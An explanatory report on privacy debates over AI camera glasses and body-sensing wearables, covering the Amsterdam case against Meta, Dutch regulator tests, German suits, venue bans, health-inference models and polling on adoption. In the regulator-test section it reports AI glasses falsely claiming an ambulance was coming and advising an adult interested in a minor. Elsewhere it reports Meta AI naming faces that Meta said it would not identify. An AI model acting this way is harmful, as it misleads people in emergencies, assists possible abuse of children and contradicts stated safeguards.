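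At the hearing, Meta's lawyers also made the new claim that the device covers each face with a grey oval before sending a picture to Meta's servers, and said that the assistant refuses requests to identify people, according to The Firewall's *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt*. If the blurring works reliably, it would be one of the best protections bystanders have, because their faces would reach neither contractors nor AI models.

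The Firewall's journalists then looked through the glasses at photos of Donald Trump, Tim Cook, the former Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte and Mark Zuckerberg and asked Meta AI who they were seeing, and it named them. When the journalists themselves pasted grey ovals over faces and shared those pictures with Meta AI, it couldn't name anyone. This suggests that the glasses had not blurred the faces it recognized.

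The test contradicts what Meta's lawyers said about identification, but The Firewall has a stake in the result and used photos of very famous people. An AI model can learn what a president looks like from news pictures without being able to name a stranger on a tram. The glasses might also treat a face in a photo differently from a live one. The Firewall is also wrong to argue that the assistant breaks the EU AI Act by describing people's emotions, because the passage it quotes bans emotion recognition only at work and in education.

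Finally, Meta argued that politicians or the regulator, not a judge, should decide on a ban. The cabinet rejected a general ban in September and the AP opposes one too, which supports Meta's position. A judge would also have a weak basis for banning a lawful product because it seems undesirable. But the organizations argue that selling the glasses already breaks the law, and it is a court's job to decide whether it does, whatever the cabinet's view.

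The court has until 24 December to rule. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

### What the Dutch regulator tested

The AP had already warned in September that filming other people with camera glasses is almost always illegal. In September and October it examined six models on sale in the Netherlands, and it tested two of them in depth in simulated situations where someone's safety was at stake. It announced the results on 19 November.

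*The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that only one of the six pairs had a recording light that stood out from some distance in everyday lighting. Manufacturers say the glasses shouldn't be able to keep recording when the light is covered, but five of the six did, and the sixth shows that a manufacturer can prevent it.

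The AP also found security flaws in several models. Someone nearby could connect to the glasses without the owner's login details, take photos and videos, and download any that the owner hadn't yet moved to a phone. A stranger could therefore use the glasses to record bystanders even if the wearer meant well. One pair made a recording during the tests without the user noticing.

Every AI feature the AP tested sent data to external servers, mostly outside the EU. In one case the data went to China, although the privacy statement listed Singapore. Users couldn't find out which AI models handled their data or which companies received it.

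Some of the most alarming test results were unrelated to privacy. When a tester asked for advice on resuscitating someone, one pair of glasses repeatedly said that an ambulance was on its way, though nobody had called one. Another pair gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor. The glasses also made mistakes with medicine leaflets and extreme weather warnings, according to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026). The AP supervises both AI and privacy in the Netherlands, so its advice against buying the glasses is based on both kinds of problem.

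The AP did not name the six models, because it had examined only a sample of the market, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026). Withholding the names is fair to makers whose products happened to be sampled, but it makes the results much less useful. Shoppers can't look for the model whose camera stops when someone covers the light, and its maker gets no credit. No one can use the tests as direct evidence against Meta, either.

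### Why the regulator opposes a general ban

The AP considers the glasses currently unsafe and advises against buying them, but it doesn't want the government to ban them outright. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that banning everything creates some room at first but that the country couldn't sustain it. She wants people to become more aware of such products and better able to deal with them. The AP also sees benefits for people with visual impairments or reading difficulties, though it notes that they especially need answers they can trust.

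The digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which supports the Amsterdam case, disagreed the same day in *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026). The headline means "Regulator leaves peeping glasses on the market despite safety risks".

The criticism has some merit. Advice not to buy works best on careful people, who would probably have asked before filming anyone. A warning about privacy won't deter a man who wants to film women at a festival. But Verdier's argument applies mainly to permanent bans on a whole type of product. It doesn't show that the Netherlands couldn't keep individual models off the market until their makers fix the light and the security flaws.

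Hans Anders, a chain of opticians, has gone further than the cabinet or the AP by deciding to stop selling the glasses. Opticians introduced the glasses to Dutch customers, so their decisions matter more than those of most shops. A retailer can also stop selling a product without proving that it is illegal. But its withdrawal doesn't bind competitors, so customers can still buy the glasses elsewhere.

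### Two legal theories in Germany

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) announced on 24 November that it had sued Ray-Ban's owner, Luxottica, at Berlin's higher regional court. It objects that Ray-Ban's online shop doesn't tell customers before they pay that they may be legally responsible for the data their glasses collect about other people. The federation has also started proceedings against Meta over advertising it considers misleading, and argues that a small blinking white light doesn't adequately inform people in public. Neither company had agreed to stop after receiving a warning letter.

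If vzbv wins against Luxottica, the company will probably have to show a clearer warning at the checkout. The warning could put off some customers, especially if it mentions fines, but the glasses would stay on sale.

The Berlin nonprofit HateAid filed a criminal complaint on 12 August accusing Meta and several retailers of breaking German digital privacy law by selling Meta's smart glasses, according to Reuters' *Germany* (2026). German law bans devices whose design makes them especially suited to covert recording. If prosecutors and courts decided that the Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer is such a device, it would be illegal even with a warning label.

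The Federal Network Agency has concluded that the ban doesn't apply to smart glasses because they have a recording light. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, has asked for a planned law against digital violence to extend the ban to devices that are technically capable of recording unnoticed. People with disabilities who use them as an aid would be exempt. The federal government may not include this proposal in its draft.

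The Bundesrat's test of whether a device is technically capable of recording unnoticed would end the argument over how many people notice a small white light. But a phone in a shirt pocket also meets that test, so lawmakers would have to explain why the ban covers glasses but not phones. They would probably do so by again judging devices partly by how they look.

### Bans by place

Owners of cafés and concert halls can ban camera glasses without waiting for any of these cases. In September the AP advised hospitals, courts and religious buildings to ban them in their house rules, because visitors there need to trust that nobody is secretly filming them, according to Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026). In November it extended the advice to owners and managers of premises generally, including cafés and festivals.

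Courts already have the authority to keep smart glasses out. In February 2026, a Los Angeles judge made Meta's team take off their glasses under ordinary court rules. Her court typically prohibits cameras, and judges may limit recording in their own courtrooms, according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Team Scolded in LA Trial for Bringing AI Glasses to Courtroom*. Alan Butler, the president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected most judges to respond as strongly to attempts at improper recording (EPIC's *The Verge* (2026)).

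Other bans and proposals cover places such as Wetherspoon's pubs in Britain and schools in Western Australia. A school can enforce such a rule more easily than a pub because teachers see the same pupils every day and would notice a new pair of thick-framed glasses, while bar staff see each stranger for only a few seconds.

| Where | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several Dutch music venues | Ban on camera glasses | In force |
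| Los Angeles County courts | General limits on cameras, which judges apply to glasses | In force |
| Dutch cafés, festivals, hospitals and religious buildings | AP advice to ban the glasses in house rules | Voluntary, so each owner decides |
| Hamburg | Motion for restrictions | Proposed |
| Norway | Temporary ban | Proposed |
| United Kingdom | Limits in certain settings and on sales to certain users | Under consideration |

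Satvir Kaur, a British safeguarding minister, described the UK's options to parliament in the autumn, according to a photo caption in The Firewall's article on the hearing. Limiting sales to certain users would be unusual. A shop could check a customer's age, but it has no practical way to tell which adults intend to film strangers.

Norway's proposed ban would be temporary, so it avoids part of Verdier's objection. She accepts that a ban creates room at first but doubts that it can last. The value of a temporary ban would depend on what Norway did in the meantime. It could set requirements for indicator lights and tamper protection, so that makers would know what to build before returning to the market. If it did nothing, the same glasses would come back a year or two later.

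Some Asian governments have focused on the design of the glasses instead. South Korea's privacy regulator met Samsung in July to discuss a recording light or sound for the company's upcoming AI glasses, and Samsung says that covering or damaging the light will stop the camera immediately. In China, ten companies signed a voluntary code for AI glasses in June, under the guidance of the industry ministry. But Chinese online shops sell stickers that cover the light for as little as 2 yuan (about 30 US cents), so the code will have little effect unless the camera detects them.

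### What each kind of ban can do

| | Sales ban | Place ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | New pairs from the sellers it covers, across a whole country | Every brand, old or new, but only on the premises |
| Enforcement | Authorities check a limited number of sellers, but imports are difficult to stop | Staff have to recognize the glasses on someone's face |
| Prescription lenses | Owners keep their pairs, and new buyers choose ordinary frames | Wearers need a second pair to see inside |
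| Disabled wearers | Nobody can buy the aid without an exception | They may have to explain their disability at each door |

An order against Meta in Amsterdam would not remove the several thousand pairs already in the Netherlands or the more than seven million worldwide, and tourists would keep bringing theirs. If the man at the Rotterdam festival filmed in August 2025, he may have got his glasses abroad or online, because Dutch opticians only began selling Meta's around that autumn. A sales ban works gradually, by keeping a product from becoming common, so it would do much more in a country where few people own the glasses than in one where they're already popular.

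Bans on smart glasses in particular places can take effect immediately, but they only work if staff notice the glasses. The Netherlands has about 18 million people. If they owned 5,000 pairs, and owners were as likely as anyone else to attend a festival and wore their glasses there, a festival with 10,000 visitors would have roughly three wearers. Security guards would have to spot them among thousands of people in ordinary glasses or sunglasses, and HateAid's survey suggests that most adults can't confidently tell the difference.

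The Nearby Glasses app could help staff, but it misses brands that aren't on its list, can mistake a virtual reality headset for glasses and can't pick out the wearer in a crowd.

A ban on smart glasses can be useful even if staff rarely manage to enforce it. Honest wearers will leave their glasses at home once they know the venue doesn't accept filming. A woman who notices the camera can also report the wearer just for having the glasses on, and staff can make him leave without proof that he was recording.

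Prescription lenses make bans harder to apply fairly. Someone who needs their Ray-Ban Metas to see can't put them away at the door like a phone. They could carry an ordinary pair, which is a modest burden if they know about the rule in advance. A venue could also put an opaque sticker over the camera. A covered camera is easy for other people to check, unlike the recording light, and the wearer can still see. The microphones would keep working, so a sticker wouldn't be enough in a courtroom or a doctor's office.

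Blind and low-vision wearers would lose more from a ban than other wearers. Banning cameras in hospitals is sensible, but hospitals are full of signs, forms and medicine labels that a blind patient might want the assistant to read. Staff can make an exception, but to ask for one the wearer has to disclose a disability to a stranger, possibly several times a day. A sales ban with an exception for them would require proof only once, at the shop, but other people would still see a camera and have no way to know why the wearer was allowed to have it.

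Banning smart glasses from toilets and changing rooms is the better first step against covert filming there. Such bans apply to every brand, take effect immediately and barely inconvenience legitimate wearers, because hardly anyone needs a camera in those places. Bans of this kind don't help on a street or a public beach, where no owner sets house rules. Protecting people there requires glasses with better privacy safeguards or fewer glasses in use, and only rules for makers and sellers can bring about either.

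### Phones can film covertly too

The usual objection to these proposals is that almost everyone already carries a camera. *We zijn zelf de grootste privacyschenders*, an article on the Dutch internet policy website Netkwesties, groups camera glasses with phones, doorbells and cars, and argues that the GDPR barely regulates how private individuals violate each other's privacy.

Banning smart glasses would not end covert filming, because a person can also film with a phone while pretending to read a message. Some of the people who now film covertly with glasses would switch to something else, but nobody has measured how many.

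But the reply assumes that covert filming is as easy with a phone as with glasses, which is doubtful. Glasses point where the wearer looks, leave both hands free, and can keep filming during a conversation. The difference is largest where a raised phone would be most conspicuous. A man holding up a phone outside a row of toilets would attract attention within seconds, while a man standing there in sunglasses might appear to be waiting for a friend.

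The comparison between glasses and phones is more convincing on a busy street, where a law that banned glasses but ignored phones would prevent only a small share of unwanted footage. A rule against secretly filming or harassing people with any device would cover more of the harm.

Phones also provide a precedent for banning devices in particular places. Courts restrict them, and swimming pools commonly forbid using them in changing rooms. Few people see these rules as a reason to ban phones from shops. Visitors can comply by putting a phone in a bag, but people who need their smart glasses to see can't put them away unless they have brought another pair.

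## Rings, watches and bands that record body signals

Rings, watches and bands that measure body signals collect almost nothing about bystanders, and the wearer chooses to use them. None of the bans proposed for camera glasses would affect a ring that tracks sleep. The main privacy risk is what software can infer about the wearer from the measurements. Someone who tracks their sleep also gives the maker data that can suggest whether they are pregnant, depressed or out of work.

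### From a pulse to an inference

Most health watches and rings shine light into the skin and measure how much comes back. Each heartbeat changes the amount, so the device can count beats and time the gaps between them. Other sensors measure movement, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance, which tends to rise with stress.

A watch infers sleep from movement and heart rhythm, since no wrist sensor measures sleep directly. Software can similarly infer other conditions from changes that tend to occur together. Pregnancy, for example, affects a person's pulse, how much they walk and how they move.

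Bands that read muscle signals can infer an intention to move, which is very different from a plan or an opinion. The Meta Neural Band, a wristband that controls Meta's glasses, picks up electrical activity in the muscles at the wrist. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), some users can now write a WhatsApp message by tracing letters on any surface, and the band detects the intended movement before anyone could see it.

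Consumers can now buy brain sensors too. NextSense's Smartbuds, earbuds launched in February 2026, measure brain activity and play sounds meant to deepen sleep. Brain sensors paired with algorithms can predict when someone is likely to be productive, according to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026).

### What Google's and Apple's models can infer

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google model trained on data from 5 million users of Fitbit trackers and Pixel Watches in more than 100 countries. The dataset contains over 2 billion hours of data, or about 400 hours per person. (The paper also gives a figure of over a trillion minutes, but 2 billion hours is 120 billion minutes, so the larger figure probably counts each sensor signal separately.) An earlier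 Google model, described in *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024), used up to 40 million hours of data from about 165,000 people.

The researchers first hid parts of each day's data and trained the model to fill in the gaps. This taught the model how pulse, movement and sleep normally relate to each other, without requiring any information about anyone's health. The researchers then used questionnaire answers and, in some cases, blood test results from 13,985 other volunteers to fit simple formulas that predict a person's answers from their sensor data. They tested these formulas on 35 tasks.

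Apple's researchers studied fewer people but followed them for longer. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.5 billion hours of data from 161,855 people, an average of about 94 weeks each. The data were hourly values of 27 measures, such as step count, walking speed and resting heart rate. They tested the model on 57 tasks and usually got the best results by combining it with an older Apple model that uses the pulse signal itself.

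Both papers report a score called AUC. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who has a condition above a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Inference | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Apple, combined | 0.92 |
| Being in work | Google | 0.91 |
| Smoking | Google | 0.87 |
| Diabetes | Apple, combined | 0.83 |
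| Being on Medicaid, public insurance mainly for people on low incomes | Google | 0.81 |
| Respiratory infection | Apple, combined | 0.76 |
| Depression, by questionnaire score | Google | 0.73 |
| Persistent stress, by questionnaire score | Google | 0.71 |

A model that scores 0.92 for pregnancy, which is different from being right 92% of the time, can still be wrong about most of the women it flags. Suppose 40 of 1,000 women are pregnant. With that score, the model could catch roughly 84% of the pregnancies while wrongly flagging 16% of the other women. It would flag about 34 women who are pregnant and 154 who aren't, so more than four in five of the flags would be wrong.

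In this example, 18% of the flagged women are pregnant, compared with 4% of the whole group. That is far too inaccurate for a pregnancy test, but the list would be valuable to a company selling prams because advertisers don't need certainty.

Some of the predictions are little better than what a company could guess from demographic facts such as age. Google's model beat predictions based only on such facts on 24 of the 30 tasks where the researchers compared the two, but not on the other six. Many of the answers were also self-reported, and people who buy a Fitbit or an Apple Watch aren't typical of the population.

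### What the participants agreed to

The 5 million people in Google's training data had agreed to let the company use their de-identified data to develop health and wellness products. *SensorLM* (2025), a paper on another Google model, quotes similar consent wording that let Fitbit use people's data to create health products "for you and others". A wearer who read that wording might expect a better sleep score, but probably wouldn't expect a test of whether their pulse and movements can reveal that they are on Medicaid.

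Google did not link the 5 million people's data to other information about them. The answers about work and Medicaid came from volunteers in a separate mental health study. But once researchers have fitted a formula to volunteers' answers, a company could apply it to anyone with a similar device. It could then infer depression in a wearer who has never told anyone about it.

Apple's data came from people who joined the Apple Heart and Movement Study through a research app, gave informed consent and chose which types of data to share. This is closer to what most people would think of as agreeing to research. The consent form also prevents Apple from sharing the sensor data, according to *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), so outside scientists can't easily check Apple's results.

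### The Oura dispute

Oura, a Finnish company, makes a ring that tracks sleep, heart rate and temperature. Its largest business customer is the US Department of Defense. When Oura publicized its work with the department in late summer 2025, people on social media accused it of giving or selling customers' health data to the government.

Much of the anger concerned Palantir, a data analysis company that works for defense, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. According to BGR's *Why Are Some People Getting Rid Of Their Oura Rings?*, Oura used a Palantir service called FedStart, which helps companies meet federal security requirements. Some customers posted videos of themselves throwing their rings away.

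*Oura Ring users question its ties to Palantir and U.S. military projects* (2025) corrected the false claim that Oura was passing ordinary customers' data to the military. Other people, it noted, objected on principle to buying from a company that works with the military, so no privacy safeguard would have satisfied them.

Tom Hale, Oura's chief executive, responded in his first TikTok video that the company didn't sell data to third parties "without your explicit consent", according to TechCrunch's *Smart ring maker Oura's CEO addresses recent backlash*. He said the military program ran in a separate, secure environment and that the government had no access to customers' health data. The only people sharing data with a military program would be service members who had joined it and agreed to share.

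At a conference on 8 September, Hale went further and said, "We will never sell your data to anyone, ever." According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Ōura CEO insists they’ll never sell your data*, he described a "small commercial relationship" with Palantir and said that its systems didn't connect to Oura's.

Oura's explanation is plausible, and no evidence has emerged that the military received ordinary customers' data. But a promise not to sell data doesn't stop Oura from drawing new inferences from it, and a court can order a company to hand over data it would never sell. Limitless customers also found that a company's promises can become less reassuring when the company is sold.

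The dispute doesn't seem to have done Oura serious commercial damage. Later in September the company announced it had sold 5.5 million rings since its launch, and in October it raised more than $900 million at a valuation of about $11 billion. These figures don't show how many customers left, since most of those sales came before the dispute and anyone who threw away a ring had already paid for it. Sales might also have grown faster without the dispute.

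### Where US health privacy law stops

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, limits what doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors can do with patients' information. Its protection depends on who holds the data. It covers a heart rhythm reading taken by a cardiologist, but usually not the same reading when a watch the patient bought takes it and sends it to the manufacturer.

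The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of this gap. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include selling data after promising never to do so. In 2021 it settled with Flo Health, whose period-tracking app had shared users' health information with companies including Facebook after promising to keep it private. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also covers apps that track sleep or mental health. But as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the law that gives the FTC these powers doesn't require a company to have a privacy policy or let customers see and delete their data.

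A bill in Congress, the MIND Act, would direct the FTC to study data that can reveal thoughts and emotions, but it had stalled by May 2026. A 2024 survey by the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, found that 29 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies appeared to place no meaningful limits on their access to this data.

### Washington's health data law

Washington State's My Health My Data Act has been in force for most companies since March 2024. It covers health information that HIPAA leaves out, including vital signs and health conditions that a company infers from other data with an algorithm. A pregnancy inferred from step counts and pulse would therefore count as health data, even if the wearer never mentioned it.

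A company needs the wearer's consent to collect more health data than the requested product requires. Selling the data requires a separate signed authorization, which expires after a year. Wearers can have their data deleted and can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The Act doesn't protect people acting as employees, so it's little help to workers whose employers give them fitness trackers.

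### State laws on neural data

Several other states have laws specifically about neural data, meaning measurements of the brain or nerves. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws before Delaware added a sixth in September 2026.

| State | Status in early December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | In force since August 2024 | Covers neural data only if the company uses or intends to use it to identify someone |
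| California | In force since January 2025 | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural data |
| Montana | In force since October 2025 | Excludes physical effects of nerve activity, such as movement |
| Connecticut | In force since July 2026 | Covers only the central nervous system |
| Vermont | Signed in 2026 | Lists rights but has no means of enforcing them |
| Delaware | Signed on 2 September 2026, in force from January 2027 | Not yet in force |

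Connecticut's definition of neural data doesn't cover muscle-sensing wristbands, because it leaves out the peripheral nervous system, which includes the nerves that control the hand's muscles. California's and Montana's definitions both include peripheral nerves, but Montana's excludes movement, and a company could argue that the band measures movement.

Vermont's law became weaker before the governor signed it. In February, the law firm Cooley (2026) listed the bill among those that would let individuals sue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the final law recognizes rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought but doesn't explain how anyone can exercise them. Vermont also passed a general privacy law with extra protection for consumer health data, but only the attorney general can enforce it and it doesn't take effect until 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance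 Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that even a good definition of neural data wouldn't protect the mind, because companies can infer mental activity from the rest of the body. Google's results support his argument, since SensorFM predicted depression and stress without any brain measurements. Few people record their brain waves, but millions record their pulse and movement, which a law limited to brain waves wouldn't protect.

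Delaware's law comes closer to addressing this. According to the State of Delaware, it requires opt-in consent for neural data and treats inferences from other data as sensitive when someone uses them to "reveal or identify" a sensitive category. Consumer Reports says the law also bans the sale of sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary for the product the customer requested.

Raw measurements may still deserve protection, because nobody knows what future software will be able to infer from them. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asked KFF Health News what companies might be able to read in five years from today's data. A rule that covers only known inferences would do little about those that become possible later.

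### Health data under the GDPR

The EU's GDPR gives health data special protection, whether a hospital or a ring maker holds it. It defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. A company usually needs explicit consent to process this data, as it does for face recognition.

The EU's Court of Justice has also protected data from which sensitive facts can be inferred. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the name deserved the same protection as a direct statement of it. By the same reasoning, data from which a company infers a pregnancy should count as health data. The status of a step count is less clear, because it may reveal nothing about health until someone analyzes it.

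A wearer in Paris therefore starts with stronger protection than one in Texas. But explicit consent is often just a box on a setup screen, and people who have already bought a ring have a strong incentive to tick it. The GDPR gives the Paris wearer more control if they refuse consent or later withdraw it.

### Employers, insurers and police

Police have used wearable data in murder investigations. In Connecticut, Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had killed his wife, Connie, in December 2015. Her Fitbit recorded her moving around the house about an hour after the time he gave for her death, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2022.

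The US life insurer John Hancock announced in 2018 that it would add a fitness program to all its policies. Customers can share activity data from a wearable to earn discounts or other rewards. Taking part is optional, but customers who keep their data private pay more than those who get the discount.

The same year, West Virginia's state health plan put more direct pressure on public employees by proposing that they use a wellness app called Go365, which could track their steps, or pay $25 a month. Teachers objected, and the state dropped the requirement around the time of a statewide strike that was mainly about pay and health insurance.

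The US military is one employer that has used Oura rings. According to *Sleep, Stress, and Military Readiness*, a study of service members that ended in May 2021 gave commanders information to help them schedule training and recovery. This could help exhausted soldiers, but a soldier may find it harder to refuse a program their commander supports than a customer would find it to decide against buying a ring.

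These cases mostly involved direct measurements, such as steps and sleep, and none involved an employer or insurer using AI to detect an illness that someone had kept secret. California lawmakers have acted before there is much evidence of such use. Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026) reports that the governor signed a ban on using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states in the week of 28 September 2026. The new laws also limit employers' collection of neural data, according to Tech Times' *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026).

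### Why body sensors have met less resistance

The Apple Watch has measured heart rate since 2015 without much public opposition. When Apple announced Siri Recap for the watch, critics predicted a backlash within days. The company and the device were the same, so the different reaction probably had more to do with what the new feature recorded.

A sleep-tracking ring barely affects the privacy of people near the wearer, so strangers have no reason to ask the wearer to remove it and cafés have no reason to ban it. The wearer also gets something useful in return for the data, which bystanders recorded by smart glasses usually don't.

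The harm from collecting body signals is also less obvious. It's easy to understand why a woman wouldn't want a contractor to watch her undress, but a day of heart rates is a long column of numbers. The harm depends on what a company infers from those numbers, which the wearer may never see. People can't object to a prediction they don't know about, so the lack of protest isn't good evidence that they would accept it.

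Wearers can become much less relaxed about their data when they think about who else might use it. Fortune (2024) reported that Google searches for "period tracking apps" jumped in the week before the 2024 US presidential election, and that some women feared a new Trump administration could use fertility data against them. Deleting a period app would remove one record but leave the temperature and pulse readings on a watch. Oura's customers and West Virginia's teachers also objected when they thought the government or an employer would benefit from their data, though both groups might have been happy to count their steps for their own use.

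Body data can occasionally harm people other than the wearer. The fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes in 2017, and the routes of soldiers who used the app revealed the locations of military bases. These soldiers had chosen to track their runs, but the map also exposed colleagues who had never used Strava.

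## Whether privacy concerns reduce adoption

Google Glass is the only one of the eight products below whose failure the evidence links to privacy, and its price explains that failure at least as well. The last column rates the evidence that privacy concerns caused each outcome.

| Product | What it records | Where processing happens | Signal to bystanders | What happened | Evidence that privacy caused it |
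|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass | Photos, video and sound, on command | Glasses and online services | Lit screen | Left the consumer market in 2015 | Moderate |
| Humane AI Pin | Photos, video and voice, on command | Mostly Humane's servers | Trust Light | Shut down in February 2025 | Very weak |
| Friend | Nearby sound, all day | Cloud | Light while listening | Relaunched in July 2026 | Too little sales data |
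| Limitless Pendant | Conversations, all day | App and cloud | White light | Sold to Meta, closed to new customers | Weak, except perhaps for its exit from seven markets |
| Bee | Conversations, all day | Amazon's servers | Green light | Sold to Amazon, still available | Too little sales data |
| Apple Watch audio features | Nearby speech | Watch, iPhone and Apple's servers | Chime for Live Rewind, none for Siri Recap | In beta, no EU launch yet | Too early |
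| Ray-Ban Meta | Photos, video, voice and images for the assistant | Phone, or Meta's servers for AI | White light | Millions sold, growth now slower | Weak |
| Oura ring | Body signals | App and Oura's servers | Not needed | 5.5 million sold by September 2025 | No lasting effect visible |

Glass and the Pin recorded only on command and are no longer sold, while Friend and Bee listen all day and are still on sale. Warning bystanders didn't keep Glass or the Pin on the market either. Google said it had designed Glass to notify people nearby with sounds and lights, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, and the Pin had a lamp for the same purpose.

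Glass and the Pin were expensive for what they did. Ray-Ban Metas cost far less than Glass and also work as ordinary sunglasses. Analysts quoted in *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* credit the glasses' success to a partnership between technology and fashion, which Glass lacked. But strangers also don't recognize a fashionable frame as a camera, so it's hard to tell how much of the success is due to the glasses' looks and how much to people not noticing the camera.

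Privacy can also reduce adoption by leading companies to keep products out of some markets. Privacy law may be why Limitless cut off customers in seven markets and why Apple is holding back its new features in the EU. The people affected might have been happy to use the products.

### What people tell pollsters

CNIL surveyed 2,128 adults online from 22 to 29 January 2026, using a sample chosen to represent the French population. Of these, 67% thought smart glasses posed a risk to people's privacy. They worried about consent, the use of their image (including in deepfakes) and what would happen to the data. This is good evidence that concern is widespread, but people can see a risk in a product and still buy it.

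A 2024 Monash University survey of more than 1,000 Australians found that owners of smart glasses thought the glasses improved their self-image and social ties, while non-users feared privacy breaches and social disruption. These fears may have stopped non-users from buying the glasses. But owners also had a reason to play down the risks that people who never wanted the glasses did not have.

Security.org surveyed 1,096 US adults in July for its *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*. Among people unlikely to buy smart glasses, 67% gave price as a reason, 56% privacy and 43% a lack of usefulness. They could choose several reasons. Since 67% chose price, at most 33% could have chosen privacy but not price, so at least 23% chose both.

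That 33% is a share of only the non-owners who were unlikely to buy. The report gives conflicting figures for the size of that group, 45% of non-owners in one place and 59% in another. At most 15% or 19% of all non-owners, depending on which figure is right, were therefore put off by privacy and not by price. Some of them probably saw no use for the glasses either, so fixing the privacy problems would not have persuaded all of them to buy.

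Price was also a more common concern than privacy in a British poll on wearables in general, which Fernandes (2025) presented for the polling company YouGov in *Nearly half of Britons concerned about wearable tech privacy*. According to DIGIT, 59% of more than 2,000 adults thought wearables were too expensive and 48% were concerned about privacy. A quarter said better data protection would make them more likely to upgrade their devices. That question comes closer to measuring an effect on sales, but people can easily say yes in a poll without going on to upgrade.

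Forrester's *Meta Connect 2025* describes a poll in which 79% of respondents neither owned AI glasses nor wanted any. Many saw no need for them, while others distrusted AI, partly over privacy. In a survey of 1,000 US adults about Google Glass, 45% said they wouldn't wear it because of its appearance or because they expected it to be irritating, according to TweakTown's *Survey says that only 1 out of 10 Americans would wear Google*.

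Polls on willingness to buy give wildly different answers:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, 2025 | Non-owners interested in buying within a year | 48.2% |
| Security.org, July 2026 | Non-owners at least slightly likely to buy within a year | 25% |
| YouGov, undated | US adults considering a purchase within a year | 5% |

S&P Global's *Metaverse Survey* (2025) warns that interest is "far from a perfect proxy" for buying. Respondents who say they are "interested" or "slightly likely" have not committed to buying, so YouGov's 5% figure is probably the best guide to near-term sales. With a gap this large, it is also pointless to look for a small privacy effect by comparing different companies' polls.

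People also use products they have doubts about. The Next Web reports Pew findings that 71% of US adults expect AI to make personal data less secure and that 51% don't use AI chatbots. If so, at least 20% of US adults use chatbots despite that expectation. Similarly, nearly 60% of consumers in a survey by Qualcomm, which makes chips for wearables, wanted data from the devices to stay private or be shared only with permission, according to 界面新闻's *高通调研：超七成智能眼镜用户经常使用AI，近六成关注隐私* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 12,000 people surveyed already used wearables or might buy them, so their wish for privacy had not put them off wearables altogether.

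Privacy worries might even lead some people to buy camera glasses. Bruna interviewed seven users and 15 non-users between March and August 2026 for the study the EDPB commissioned. Bruna found that people film to have evidence in disputes, and described non-users as "between resistance and regret" about not having the glasses when they might have needed them. Someone who expects others to record an argument may want their own recording. The 22 interviews can show that people reason this way, but not how common it is.

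### What people buy

Sales have grown quickly through most of the controversy. The table combines the company's own figures with estimates by Omdia, a market research firm.

| Period | Sales | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Ray-Ban Meta sales tripled | Company |
| Full year 2025 | More than 7 million AI glasses | Company |
| First half of 2026 | 3.4 million Meta glasses shipped, out of 4.2 million AI glasses worldwide | Omdia estimate |
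| Second quarter of 2026 | AI glasses sales nearly doubled | Company |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Wearables revenue up 20% to €486 million | Company, including hearing devices |

The tripling comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *Ray-Ban Meta glasses help EssilorLuxottica boost sales*, and the 7 million from EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). According to Omdia, shipments of all AI glasses rose 127% from the first half of 2025. Half of the 7 million is close to Omdia's 3.4 million, but this doesn't show that sales had stopped growing, because the second half of the year includes Christmas and shipments aren't the same as sales.

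The Swedish newspapers published their investigation into the Kenyan reviewers on 27 February 2026. In the next full quarter, April to June, sales of AI glasses nearly doubled from a year earlier (Neerman, 2026, *EssilorLuxottica doubles sales of AI glasses*). The scandal didn't cause sales to collapse, but Meta might have sold even more glasses without it.

Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when HateAid filed its criminal complaint and Hamburg's regulator published its report. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports 20% growth in wearables at constant exchange rates. That category also includes Nuance Audio hearing devices, and the company didn't publish a total for AI glasses alone, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). However, the Reuters story *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear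 sales temper AI glasses worries*, published by KSL, confirms that sales growth for Ray-Ban Meta glasses had slowed.

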